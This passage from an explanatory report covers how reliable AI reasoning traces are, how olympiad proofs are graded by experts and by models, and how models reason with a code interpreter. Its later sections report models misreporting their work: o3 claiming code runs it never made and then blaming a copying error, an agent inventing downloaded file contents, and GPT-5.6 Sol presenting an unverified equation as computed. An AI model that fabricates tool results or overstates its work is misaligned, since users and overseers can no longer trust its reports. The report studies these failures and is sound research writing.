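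A swapped record that contains no information about the maze may still help by letting the network do more computation before it answers. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) had already shown that this is possible. They trained small transformers on problems such as finding whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The models solved some problems only when they could write a row of dots before answering.

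The dots, called filler tokens, contain no intermediate results, but each one adds a position at which the network can process the problem, and many of these calculations can run in parallel. The models had difficulty learning to use them and needed training examples whose written steps split the problem into parts that the network could compute in parallel. This fits Wei and colleagues' earlier finding that a dots-only prompt did not help a model without such training.

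A maze model could use a swapped record in a similar way, working on the real maze internally while it writes about another one, but the maze experiments do not test this directly. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest a related possibility, that the intermediate text serves as extra prompt text that makes a right answer more likely, whatever it appears to mean.

### Do the maze models represent large language models?

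A maze model learned its few hundred words only from search records. A large language model was trained on a huge amount of text in which "carry the 1" is followed by the right next step, so it may have learned to use the meaning of what it writes. It also writes steps in ordinary language, not in a format the researchers chose. Results from one kind of model may not apply to the other.

Valmeekam and colleagues reply that nobody can run the same test on a leading model, because its training data are secret and its traces are too long and ambiguous for a program to decide whether they are valid. They argue that small, fully controlled experiments are a reasonable way to study the question. They accept that intermediate text can have a meaning people understand, and claim only that it can help without one.

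Their other reply is an experiment with Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters that had already trained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned it on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the search records written out in English sentences. They describe the results as largely consistent with those from the small models, but the scores, in percent of mazes solved, suggest otherwise:

| Fine-tuning data | Wilson | Depth-first | Kruskal | Random walls | Caves |
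|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 14.5 |
| Paths only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 98.5 | 0.2 | 61.5 |
| Correct records and paths | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 6.0 | 53.4 |
| Swapped records and paths | 98.0 | 76.6 | 98.2 | 0.7 | 38.1 |

The researchers point out that the model trained on swapped records did much better than the model without fine-tuning. But training on paths alone gave at least as large a gain on every set except random walls, where both trained models solved almost nothing. The swapped records therefore seem to have contributed little or nothing. Correct records raised accuracy on depth-first mazes from 78.2% to 99.3%, and every correct solution there had a valid record. So the content of the steps mattered in this model, at least for mazes similar to those in training. The Wilson and Kruskal scores are too close to 100% to show much difference, and the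 researchers note that the model may have seen maze problems before.

The experiments with small models show that a model can benefit from steps that are wrong for the problem, and that rewarding a model for its solutions can make its steps less valid, but they don't show how common either is in large models. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that, where safety is critical, people should rely on outside checks of the solution and not on the model's written steps. Checking a maze solution is simple, because a program can follow the path and test whether it reaches the goal without hitting a wall.

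### Reading the internal activity

To learn how the model found the path, researchers would have to read the network's internal activity, because checking the path from outside does not show this. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that its method for reading this activity would have to improve before it could handle the thousands of words in a modern reasoning trace. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, the first author of the study of 36 + 59, reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to get. He writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned from this aim towards safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months.

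According to Lindsey, turning a model's internal activity into readable text is proving feasible, and Anthropic's production monitors are starting to rely on tools that do this. Lindsey adds that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Their output can read well and still be wrong, so it needs checking too.

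## Olympiad proofs judged by people and by models

A program can check a path through a maze by following it, or a numerical answer by comparing it with an answer key. A proof in ordinary English is harder to check because the argument itself has to be judged. For example, a student asked to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is always even might write 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16, then "so the sum is always even". The conclusion is true, but the student has checked only two cases, and a proof has to cover all of them. Any two odd numbers can be written as 2a + 1 and 2b + 1 for integers a and b, and their sum is 2(a + b + 1), which is even.

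Olympiad problems often state the conclusion to be proved, so there is no answer to guess. Problem 1 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) asks for a proof that, for any positive integers k and d and every large enough odd number n, all the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than d. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) marked proofs of this out of seven points. They gave one point for a formula for the digits, three for rewriting it in a form that is easy to bound, two for the bound, one for showing how large n must be, and none for repeating the conclusion.

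The graders read only the finished proof, not the reasoning trace before it. The trace's faithfulness matters less here than in the hint experiments, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it.

### The 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad

The USAMO has six problems and is among the hardest high school competitions in the United States. Students qualify through contests such as the AIME, which scores only numerical answers. The best models of early 2025 matched top students on the AIME, but their scores may have been inflated, since *MathArena* (2025) found strong signs that models had been trained on the 2024 problems. Petrov and colleagues therefore started testing models on the USAMO within hours of the problems' release.

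They tested 11 reasoning models four times on each problem. All four graders had been on their country's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) team or reached the last stage of selection for it. Two of them independently marked each solution.

The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 did best, with an average of 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3, o3 scored 9.1 and o4-mini scored 8.0. The other seven models scored 2.0 or less, below 5%. The top result is the least reliable, because DeepSeek released that version two months after the competition, so its training data could have included the problems. Most of the points came from the two easiest problems.

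The graders recorded the first serious error in each failed solution. The most common kind was flawed logic, which included calling a crucial step "trivial" without proving it. Other solutions relied on unproved assumptions or followed a hopeless approach. In a problem about a game between Alice and Bob, most models tried to prove that Bob wins, although Alice has a winning strategy.

Calculation errors were rarer. In one, the original DeepSeek-R1 computed a sum as 1,894,391 instead of 3,395,016, and wrongly ruled out a solution because the incorrect sum was not divisible by 8. A calculator would have prevented this error but not the other kinds.

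Some faults looked like side effects of training on final answers. QwQ, a model from Alibaba, correctly concluded that the solutions to Problem 5 are all the even numbers, but then answered 2 on the grounds that the boxed answer had to be a single number. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to invent references when it was stuck.

### A proof that chooses its own polynomial

Problem 2 concerns a polynomial P of degree n with real coefficients, a nonzero constant term and no repeated roots. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root if, for some k smaller than n, every degree-k divisor of P with real coefficients has at least one zero coefficient.

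Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking argued by contradiction:

1. Assume that all the roots of P are real.
2. Choose the roots 1, 2, …, n, so that P(x) = c(x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − n).
3. Then (x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − k) divides P.
4. Since 1, 2, …, k are all positive, none of this divisor's coefficients is zero.
5. This contradicts the condition on P, so P must have a root that is not real.

Much of this is good. Contradiction is a sensible approach, the third and fourth steps are correct, and the last line is what the problem asks for. With n = 3 and k = 2, for example, the divisor is x² − 3x + 2, which has no zero coefficient.

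The proof fails at step 2 because the problem supplies P, so the solver may not choose its roots. The argument considers one convenient set of roots and then claims the result for every set. If the roots are 1, −1 and 2, the first two give the divisor x² − 1, whose middle coefficient is zero. The roots 1 and 2 give a divisor with no zero coefficients, but the proof has to show that such a divisor always exists.

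Claude 3.7 Sonnet tackled the general case and made a subtler mistake. It fixed k − 1 of the roots and compared two candidates for the last one. It correctly worked out what follows if both candidates make the *same* coefficient zero. Then it wrote "Continuing this logic" and concluded that some candidate must avoid zeros altogether. But the two candidates can produce zeros in different places. Suppose k = 3, the roots are 3, −2, −1 and 6, and the fixed ones are 3 and −2:

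- (x − 3)(x + 2)(x + 1) = x³ − 7x − 6, which has no x² term
- (x − 3)(x + 2)(x − 6) = x³ − 7x² + 36, which has no x term

Neither candidate works, so the claim is false, although the roots 3, −1 and 6 do give a divisor without zeros.

Claude's algebra is still close to a correct proof. Leaving out one root at a time from any k + 1 of the roots gives k + 1 divisors of degree k. The first and last coefficients of a divisor can't be zero, so a zero coefficient has only k − 1 possible places. If every divisor had a zero coefficient, two of them would have one in the same place. Claude's calculation would then show that the product of their shared factors has two adjacent zero coefficients, which is impossible when the roots are real, distinct and nonzero. Claude's proof lacked the counting argument and this last fact, and used a common mathematical phrase in their place.

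### Five thousand graded proofs

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen people with olympiad experience marked the proofs right or wrong and accepted 43% of them. Two judges independently marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. If each judge errs independently with probability p, two judges agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², so 90.4% agreement implies an error rate of about 5% per judge.

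For problems with a numerical answer, the researchers compared how often a model got the answer right with how often it also gave a valid proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar final-answer accuracy, but requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by only 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Only 59.5% of o3's answers came with a correct proof, so about a third or more of its right answers lacked one.

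The gap was wider on harder problems with slightly older models. In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) had people examine solutions to 455 problems from the IMO shortlist, the pool from which the competition takes its questions. Where a problem had a definite final answer, DeepSeek-R1 got it right 63.2% of the time, but none of those solutions was fully correct. Of o3-mini's solutions with right answers, 14.3% were fully correct. They illustrate the usual shortcut with the problem of finding all functions that satisfy f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y). A model tries simple formulas, finds that f(x) = kx works, and gives that as the answer without showing that no other function does.

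Only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in the Open Proof Corpus contained an admission that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote all but five of these admissions. Graders of the models' work nearly always received a proof that looked finished. Petrov and colleagues note that human contestants typically know whether they have solved a problem, so graders of student work can expect some blank or unfinished pages.

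### Full marks in 2026

Petrov and colleagues suggested that training methods such as GRPO might not be enough for rigorous proofs. Within months, general-purpose reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO with proofs written in ordinary language. Each scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal.

The two scores came from different graders. IMO coordinators marked Gemini's proofs by the same criteria as the students', according to Google DeepMind (2025). OpenAI did not enter officially and had three former IMO medallists grade its model's proofs, GDN Online reports. In a statement quoted by Dawn (2025), the IMO's president said the graders found Google's solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow.

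A year after the USAMO test, GPT-5.4 scored 95.24% on the 2026 edition, according to Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026*. This score is not strictly comparable with the earlier 30%, because three models marked the proofs first and people then reviewed the marking. Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the model dots-note-3.0 got all 42 points at the IMO in July 2026. RedNote, the Chinese social media company that built it, said in a statement quoted by NDTV that no language model had done this before under the IMO's official judging. Huawei announced a perfect score in the same week. Developers have therefore long since surpassed the models tested in early 2025.

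The leading model has also become more reliable at reporting its failures. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a test that asks a model to try to prove a statement that a recent research paper has shown to be false. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the grader only has to check whether the model claims one. On the August 2026 set, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed a proof. On a companion set of questions, it labelled all its wrong answers as guesses. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with public parameters, still sometimes claimed to have proved a false statement.

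A model that never "proves" these false statements could still give a faulty proof of a true one. Olympiad problems mostly ask for proofs of true statements, as the polynomial problem did, so BrokenArXiv does not replace checking the argument.

### Nine readers for one proof

Olympiad graders know that a solution exists and can prepare a marking scheme, but mathematicians checking research proofs have neither advantage. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026).

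The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have at most five such pairs, when they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that for any ε > 0, the maximum stays below n¹⁺ᵋ once n is large enough, which means it grows only slightly faster than n. A single arrangement can't refute this, because the conjecture allows a finite number of exceptions. A disproof has to describe arrangements with ever more points and prove that they contain too many pairs. The mathematicians therefore had to check a proof, whereas a program could have checked a single arrangement.

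Their verdict is strong evidence because nine people from outside OpenAI looked for errors in a single proof. The 5% error rate from the Open Proof Corpus is a poor guide to their chance of missing an error, because a research proof can be much harder to follow than an olympiad solution, but these readers could also give it far more time.

In 2026 the organisers of First Proof, a test of research problems, paid experts to grade the models' solutions over two days at Harvard. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that review of a typical proof takes half a year or more, and quotes one mathematician who calls grading AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task". The experts accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair. Some proofs were so close to this threshold that the best model scored six or seven out of ten, depending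 on the grader.

### Models as graders

Because expert time is expensive, researchers have tried to have models mark the proofs. Step graders trained on school problems are not enough for this, since an olympiad proof can fail because it leaves something out. Petrov and colleagues gave three models the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a marked proof. The table compares the average totals they gave, out of 42, with those given by the human experts. Each column is for one of the models that wrote the proofs.

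| Graded by | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | QwQ | o1-pro | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 12.6 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| o4-mini | 12.0 | 13.8 | 7.1 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| o3-mini | 18.4 | 19.6 | 23.8 | 19.3 | 19.5 |
| Claude 3.7 | 15.2 | 19.3 | 18.8 | 21.0 | 17.1 |

As a grader, o3-mini gave its own proofs about 22 times as many points as the experts did, and it ranked QwQ first of the 11 models. The marks from o4-mini were closer to the experts', but it overrated the four models from OpenAI, its own developer, by about 8.5 points on average and the seven others by only 2.8. The experts also found that OpenAI's models wrote unusually clear solutions, so o4-mini may have been rewarding good presentation.

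Models did better on the Open Proof Corpus, where they had the easier task of saying only whether a proof is correct. GPT-5 agreed with the human label on 89.3% of 292 proofs, close to the 90.4% agreement between two people. Only 36% of these proofs were correct, so rejecting every proof would have scored 64%, more than GPT-4.1's 61.4%. On proofs from the Putnam, a competition for university students, GPT-5's score fell to 83.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 85.4% to 70.9%.

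Dekoninck and colleagues attribute the improvement over the USAMO experiment to newer models, clearer prompts and the simpler right-or-wrong scale. Giving the graders a correct solution for comparison made little difference, which suggests that they had enough mathematical knowledge but had trouble finding the flaw in a proof.

Models can also help without giving a verdict. For part of the project, o4-mini listed possible gaps in each proof for the human judges, who said this made them faster and more accurate. The researchers worried that the judges would adopt the model's opinion, but the judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts no more often than before.

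### When the writer and the grader make the same mistakes

A model that can tell good proofs from bad ones, even roughly, can improve its own output. In one experiment, o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each of 60 hard problems. A proof picked at random was correct 26% of the time. When o4-mini graded each proof separately and picked the one it rated highest, the figure rose to 36%.

A tournament raised it to 47%. In this method, o4-mini compares every proof with every other and says which is better. The software then gives each proof i a rating rᵢ that fits the results as well as possible under the formula

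P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(rⱼ − rᵢ)),

and selects the proof with the highest rating. Comparing probably helps because two proofs may both look acceptable on their own, while side by side one of them has a visible gap. The gain came without any outside check, from a model grading itself. But more than half of the winners were still wrong, and no tournament can find a correct proof if all eight are faulty.

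Models tend to grade their own proofs less accurately than those of other models. In the Open Proof Corpus, o3 correctly judged 76.9% of its own proofs, compared with about 85% of proofs by other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were also least accurate on their own work, though Qwen3 was not. A model that uses a false lemma in a proof is likely to miss the error when checking it.

As an invented example, suppose a model writes 100 proofs and 40 are wrong. A grader accepts all 60 correct proofs and catches 90% of the wrong ones. It accepts the other four, so about 6% of the accepted proofs are wrong. Now suppose 10 of the 40 wrong proofs contain a kind of error that the grader never notices. It accepts those 10 and three of the other 30, so about 18% of the accepted proofs are wrong. A second reading by the same grader would catch most of the three but none of the 10.

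Repeated grading in the Open Proof Corpus shows the same pattern. Taking the majority of five GPT-5 judgments on each proof raised agreement with the human labels only from 89.3% to 90.8%. If GPT-5's mistakes had been random from one reading to the next, the vote would have removed nearly all of them, and agreement would have reached about 95%, the ceiling set by a 5% error rate in the labels. GPT-5 must therefore have made many of the same mistakes each time.

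Shared mistakes can also distort the tests of graders. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, wanted to compare the style of correct proofs only, because models that fail to solve a problem often write elegant but wrong ones. They accepted a solution if its final answer was right and the model GPT-OSS-120B found no missing steps. To test this filter, they compared it with GPT-5.4's verdicts on 200 solutions and resolved the disagreements by hand. The filter was right on 93.5%. Both models come from OpenAI, and if both had accepted the same faulty proof, nobody would have checked it by hand.

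A grading model from another developer may miss different errors, but it was probably trained on many of the same textbooks and web pages. A proof checker avoids this problem but requires proofs in a formal language, and most of the proofs discussed here are not written in one.

### Limits on submissions

Models can now write research papers faster than people can referee them. Feige (2026) writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI, and as good as papers at major theoretical computer science conferences, is becoming more common. *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC*, by Woodruff, describes an earlier experiment in which STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, gave authors AI feedback on their papers.

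STOC introduced experimental rules for its 2027 edition. The programme committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

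The previous two editions had drawn about 800 submissions. The conference's public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665 in November 2026, even with the new limit. The number of people able to referee these papers has probably not doubled. Watching an author explain a proof on video is a first test that takes a referee much less time than checking the proof. It does not replace the check, because an author can understand an argument and still overlook an error.

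The machine learning conference ICLR has also set limits for 2027. *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* allows 20 papers per author, but only one for authors who have never published at a major conference in the field.

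## Reasoning models with a code interpreter

A program-aided model such as PAL writes one program, and the printed result is the answer. Reasoning models now write some text, run a short program, read the output and continue reasoning, often several times per problem. Researchers call this tool-integrated reasoning. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) describes two early models of this kind, which could search the web, crop images and run Python before they answered.

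Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, describe the loop formally. For a problem x, each turn t consists of text yₜ and code cₜ. The interpreter runs the code and returns an output oₜ, and the model writes the next turn from everything so far:

(yₜ₊₁, cₜ₊₁) ~ π( · | x, y₀, c₀, o₀, …, yₜ, cₜ, oₜ),

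where π is the model's probability distribution over what to write next. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer.

Models usually learn to reason with a code interpreter first by imitating example solutions and then by being rewarded for correct final answers. During imitation, the loss is computed only on the text and code, so the model does not learn to write the interpreter's outputs itself. The reward does not penalize a conclusion that goes beyond what the code showed, as long as the final answer is correct.

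Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to use Python. On AIME problems, it ran code an average of 1.3 times per problem. An extra training signal that encouraged early calls raised this to 3.3 without noticeably changing accuracy. With this signal, a quarter of the attempts at one hard problem included more than 20 calls.

Tool use can fail in three ways:

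- **Invented call:** the model reports a call that never took place, or a result that no tool returned.
- **Faulty call:** the tool runs, but the code contains a mistake or does not fit the question.
- **Overdrawn conclusion:** the code and its output are correct, but the model claims more than they support.

### A search up to 10,000

Suppose a model has to decide whether 991n² + 1 is ever a perfect square when n is a positive integer. It runs this program:

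```python
from math import isqrt

found = []
for n in range(1, 10001):
    value = 991 * n * n + 1
    if isqrt(value) ** 2 == value:
        found.append(n)
print(found)
```

The output is `[]`, an empty list. The model then writes that 991n² + 1 is never a perfect square.

The run verified that none of the values for n = 1 to n = 10,000 is a square. Python calculates with whole numbers exactly, so rounding cannot have caused it to miss one, and anyone can repeat the test. But the run did not test any n above 10,000, and the model's general claim is false. The smallest n that gives a square is 12,055,735,790,331,359,447,442,538,767, which is far too large for any search of this kind to reach.

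The other failures could occur on the same problem. If the model had written 919 instead of 991, the call would be faulty. If it had written the empty list itself without running anything, the result would be invented, even though it matches what the program prints.

A finite search can be part of a proof if an argument covers the remaining cases. *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) includes a solution by Gemini 2.5 Flash that lacks such an argument. The task is to find all sets of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. A script found three sets, starting at 1, 2 and 6. The last set works because 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. The model wrote that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

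They are. If n is the smallest of the six numbers, two of the products add up to at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2) = 2n² + 6n + 2, and the third is at most (n + 4)(n + 5) = n² + 9n + 20. The sum can equal the third product only if n² − 3n − 18 ≤ 0, which means n ≤ 6, so a program that checks every pairing for n = 1 to 6 completes the proof.

### More right answers, weaker arguments

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call the overdrawn conclusion and related shortcuts *tool-induced myopia*: the model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. To measure it, they collected 1,679 competition problems for which code is helpful but not sufficient. They tested seven models on 1,000 of these, with and without Python, and kept the rest for training. They used four measures:

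- **Accuracy:** the share of right final answers.
- **Missing steps:** the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution lacks.
- **Comparisons won:** how often GPT-5 preferred the solution with Python to the same model's solution without it, using categories from the olympiad proof-grading rubric.
- **Step score:** the rating from a process reward model.

The last three measures cover only solutions with right answers. In the table, the first number in each pair is without Python and the second is with it. All figures are percentages.

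| Model | Accuracy | Missing steps | Comparisons won with Python | Step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 → 28.7 | 45.7 → 49.9 | 41.4 | 93.0 → 88.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 → 27.0 | 48.1 → 49.9 | 45.6 | 88.6 → 85.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 → 64.4 | 45.5 → 47.6 | 50.9 | 73.6 → 67.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 → 71.9 | 38.8 → 43.8 | 44.0 | 57.5 → 50.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 → 25.1 | 54.2 → 56.6 | 47.3 | 65.0 → 68.5 |
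| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 → 45.7 | 40.2 → 40.9 | 45.4 | 81.5 → 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 → 40.5 | 50.9 → 52.8 | 58.6 | 77.9 → 57.8 |
| Average | 37.8 → 43.3 | 46.2 → 48.8 | 47.6 | 76.7 → 71.1 |

On average, Python raised accuracy by 5.5 points and lowered the step score by 5.6. Solutions without it won only 52.4% of the comparisons. According to the paper's abstract, models without tools win "up to 41.5% more often". This figure is a ratio of win rates. For GPT-4.1-mini, the solutions without Python won 58.6% of the comparisons and those with it won 41.4%, a difference of 17.2 percentage points but a ratio of about 1.415.

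Python raised accuracy by 19.3 points for o4-mini and 12.5 for Claude Opus 4, but by an average of only 1.3 for the other five models. The first two were also the only models for which GPT-5 preferred the solutions with Python in more than half of the comparisons. But Claude's step score fell by 20.1 points, about half of the total decline across the seven models.

GPT-5 also classified the errors. With Python, nearly all the models made fewer calculation errors but more unjustified leaps and unproved assumptions. Solutions with more Python calls also did worse in the comparisons. The extra calls may not be the cause, because harder problems probably need more calls and are also harder to explain.

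### One judge for almost everything

GPT-5 selected the problems, compared the solutions, counted the missing steps and sorted the errors. It was also one of the seven models tested. Bias towards its own work is less of a risk here than in grading olympiad proofs, because each comparison is between two solutions by the same model. A general preference for written algebra over program output would be a bigger problem, because it would bias every comparison against Python.

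The step scores came from a different grader, which was unreliable. It rated GPT-4.1 far above GPT-5, even though GPT-5 solved nearly three times as many problems. This is probably because such graders handle long, self-correcting solutions badly.

Counting missing steps penalizes any valid solution that takes a different route from the reference solution. Even without Python, correct solutions lacked 46.2% of the reference steps, and Python raised this by only 2.6 percentage points. Some of the differences between individual models could also be due to chance. GPT-4.1 solved 246 problems without Python, so at most 246 pairs of correct solutions could be compared. Even with 246 pairs, a split of 54.4% to 45.6% is compatible with no preference.

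For many problems it is also unclear whether the missing argument is a fault. In one published example, a chess piece starts in the corner of a 7 × 7 board. It moves like a king but must change column on every move, and the task is to find the largest number of squares it can visit without repeating one. o4-mini correctly answers 43. To rule out a higher number, it only mentions a "cut-counting" argument without giving it, and for a path that visits 43 squares, it refers to a possible computer search.

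A short argument shows that the path can't have more than 43 squares. Each move changes the column by one, so the path alternates between odd and even columns. The even columns contain 21 squares, so the path can include at most 22 squares from the odd columns, for a total of at most 43. Someone who needs only the number can do without this argument, but o4-mini gives no reason why 44 is impossible, and a search that only finds a path of 43 squares would not provide one either.

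The choice of problems raises a similar doubt. GPT-5 selected the problems it classed as needing more than code, and people who checked a random sample agreed with 76.2% of those classifications. If code alone can solve some of the others, relying on it for those problems is not a mistake.

Two of the researchers also read ten high-risk solutions from each model. These had correct answers, but GPT-5 had preferred the version without Python, the step grader had flagged errors, and many reference steps were missing. They found tool-induced myopia in 38 of the 70 solutions (54.3%), which confirms that the failure exists. But the automatic measures were wrong about nearly half of these solutions, even though they were the most suspicious, and the 54.3% rate does not apply to ordinary solutions.

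Training can change this habit. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on pairs of solutions with the same answer, one with a full derivation and one that relied on the code's output. GPT-5 rated the trained model's solutions better than those of the original tool-using version in 58.2% of comparisons. Accuracy rose slightly, from 27.0% to 27.6%, but the step score fell from 85.9 to 83.3. Simply instructing the model to treat code only as a hint also improved its results in these comparisons, but lowered accuracy to 25.1%.

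### What the interpreter makes possible

Lin and Xu argue that an interpreter lets a model solve problems it could not otherwise solve. In their first argument, a solution must contain the output of a random function, a string of m bits. A model with access to the function can look up the string, but a model without access has to guess it. If the model with access writes the solution with probability p, the other writes it with probability p × 2⁻ᵐ, which is practically zero for m = 256.

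Few mathematics problems depend on a random function. The second argument applies to problems with a real algorithm, which a text-only model could in principle work through by hand. A Python loop over ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, but writing out the checks would take at least one token per number. Any limit on the length of the text therefore rules out some calculations that a short program can do. For example, few models could write out 10,000 cases in the search for a square of the form 991n² + 1.

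Lin and Xu compared their trained model, which used Python, with Qwen3-8B working only in text. The table shows the share of problems each model answered correctly in at least one attempt.

| Problems | Attempts | Text only | With Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 51.8% | 68.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| 512 hard competition problems | 1 | 35.9% | 51.3% |
| 512 hard competition problems | 256 | 68.4% | 82.0% |

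Some of the gain on the first attempt may come from the Python model's reinforcement learning. The gap after 256 attempts is better evidence that the tool helps, because the benefit of reinforcement learning on text alone tends to shrink over many attempts. Of the 512 problems, 15.4% were solvable only with Python and 1.8% only without it.

The interpreter helped with more than calculation in these tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how directly a standard algorithm would solve each problem, and even on the problems with the lowest ratings, Python added about 9 points after 256 attempts. In one trace, the model used code to test special cases, then used algebra to make a general argument.

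These scores measure only whether final answers are correct, so they do not conflict with the study of tool-induced myopia. Using Python can help a model get more answers right while making its arguments less thorough.

One of Lin and Xu's own examples contains an error that the interpreter could not catch. A polygon has m sides of length a and n sides of length b, where a and b differ, and its corners lie on a circle of radius a + b. The task is to count the pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, for which this is possible. The model set x = a / (a + b) and derived the equation

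m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π.

For each pair, the model's program tested whether the left side minus π changes sign between chosen values of x. The program printed 940, and the model gave that as its answer.

A change of sign between two test points proves that the equation has a solution between them. If the sign stays the same, there may still be solutions, because the curve can cross zero twice between the points. The program missed no solutions in this case, but the printed trace gives no reason to expect that.

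The equation is incomplete because it assumes that the centre of the circle lies inside the polygon. A triangle with sides 1, 1 and about 1.9715 fits in a circle of radius about 2.9715, which is the sum of the two different side lengths. The pair (2, 1) is therefore possible, but the program rejects it. It rejects nine other pairs for the same reason, so the correct count is 950. Lin and Xu present the trace as an example of mathematical insight turned into computation, but it also contains a formulation error. An answer key based on the same assumption would list 940 as correct.

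### Calls that never took place

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce reported that a pre-release version of o3 often claimed to have run Python code, although it had no tool for running code in those tests. In one conversation it gave a large number and said a program had confirmed that the number was prime. When the user pointed out that it was not prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake. In some conversations o3 also claimed to have used its own laptop.

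In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether training in reasoning makes such inventions more common. They wrote requests that each needed one of 296 tools, such as a tool that gives the current time in a named place. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an unsuitable one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response in both tests was to say that the necessary tool was missing. The table shows how often versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct invented or misused a tool instead, and how they scored on ordinary tool tasks.

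| Version | No tool | Unsuitable tool | Score on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| The same, then trained to admit a missing tool | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Training on GSM8K, which involves no tools, also made inventions more common. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely associated with reasoning itself. But in their comparison, the version that reasoned also learned the tool tasks much better, and its greater success at earning the reward may have strengthened its tendency to call tools.

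The 100% figure calls for further caution because, in the test with an unsuitable tool, the prompt told reasoning models to think first and then call a function, which works against the response scored as correct. Newer models also did much better when they had no tools. Qwen3-8B invented a tool in 4.1% of cases with its reasoning mode off and 5.4% with it on, a difference of about four cases in 296.

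A model can write an invented result into a file or document that remains after the conversation ends. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), a model whose download tool did not work made up the file's contents and saved them as if it had downloaded them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from the company's own research where GPT-5.6 Sol edited a draft to present an equation as computed and verified, though it had not done that work.

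OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra misreports its work less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading reports, such as false claims about actions, access to tools or checks, four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In tasks that called for a web search when the search tool was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often. On slightly updated versions of the two tests, GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol by factors of nearly 8 and nearly 16.

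These ratios do not show how common the behaviour still is, since a fall from 40% to 10% and a fall from 0.4% to 0.1% are both fourfold. OpenAI also chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the instructions its products normally include to prevent it.

A simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff was closer to everyday use. A monitoring model flagged 13.62% of GPT-6 Astra's runs for lower-severity misbehaviour, compared with 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such misbehaviour includes overstating confidence or success, but also faults unrelated to reporting.

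### What an execution log settles

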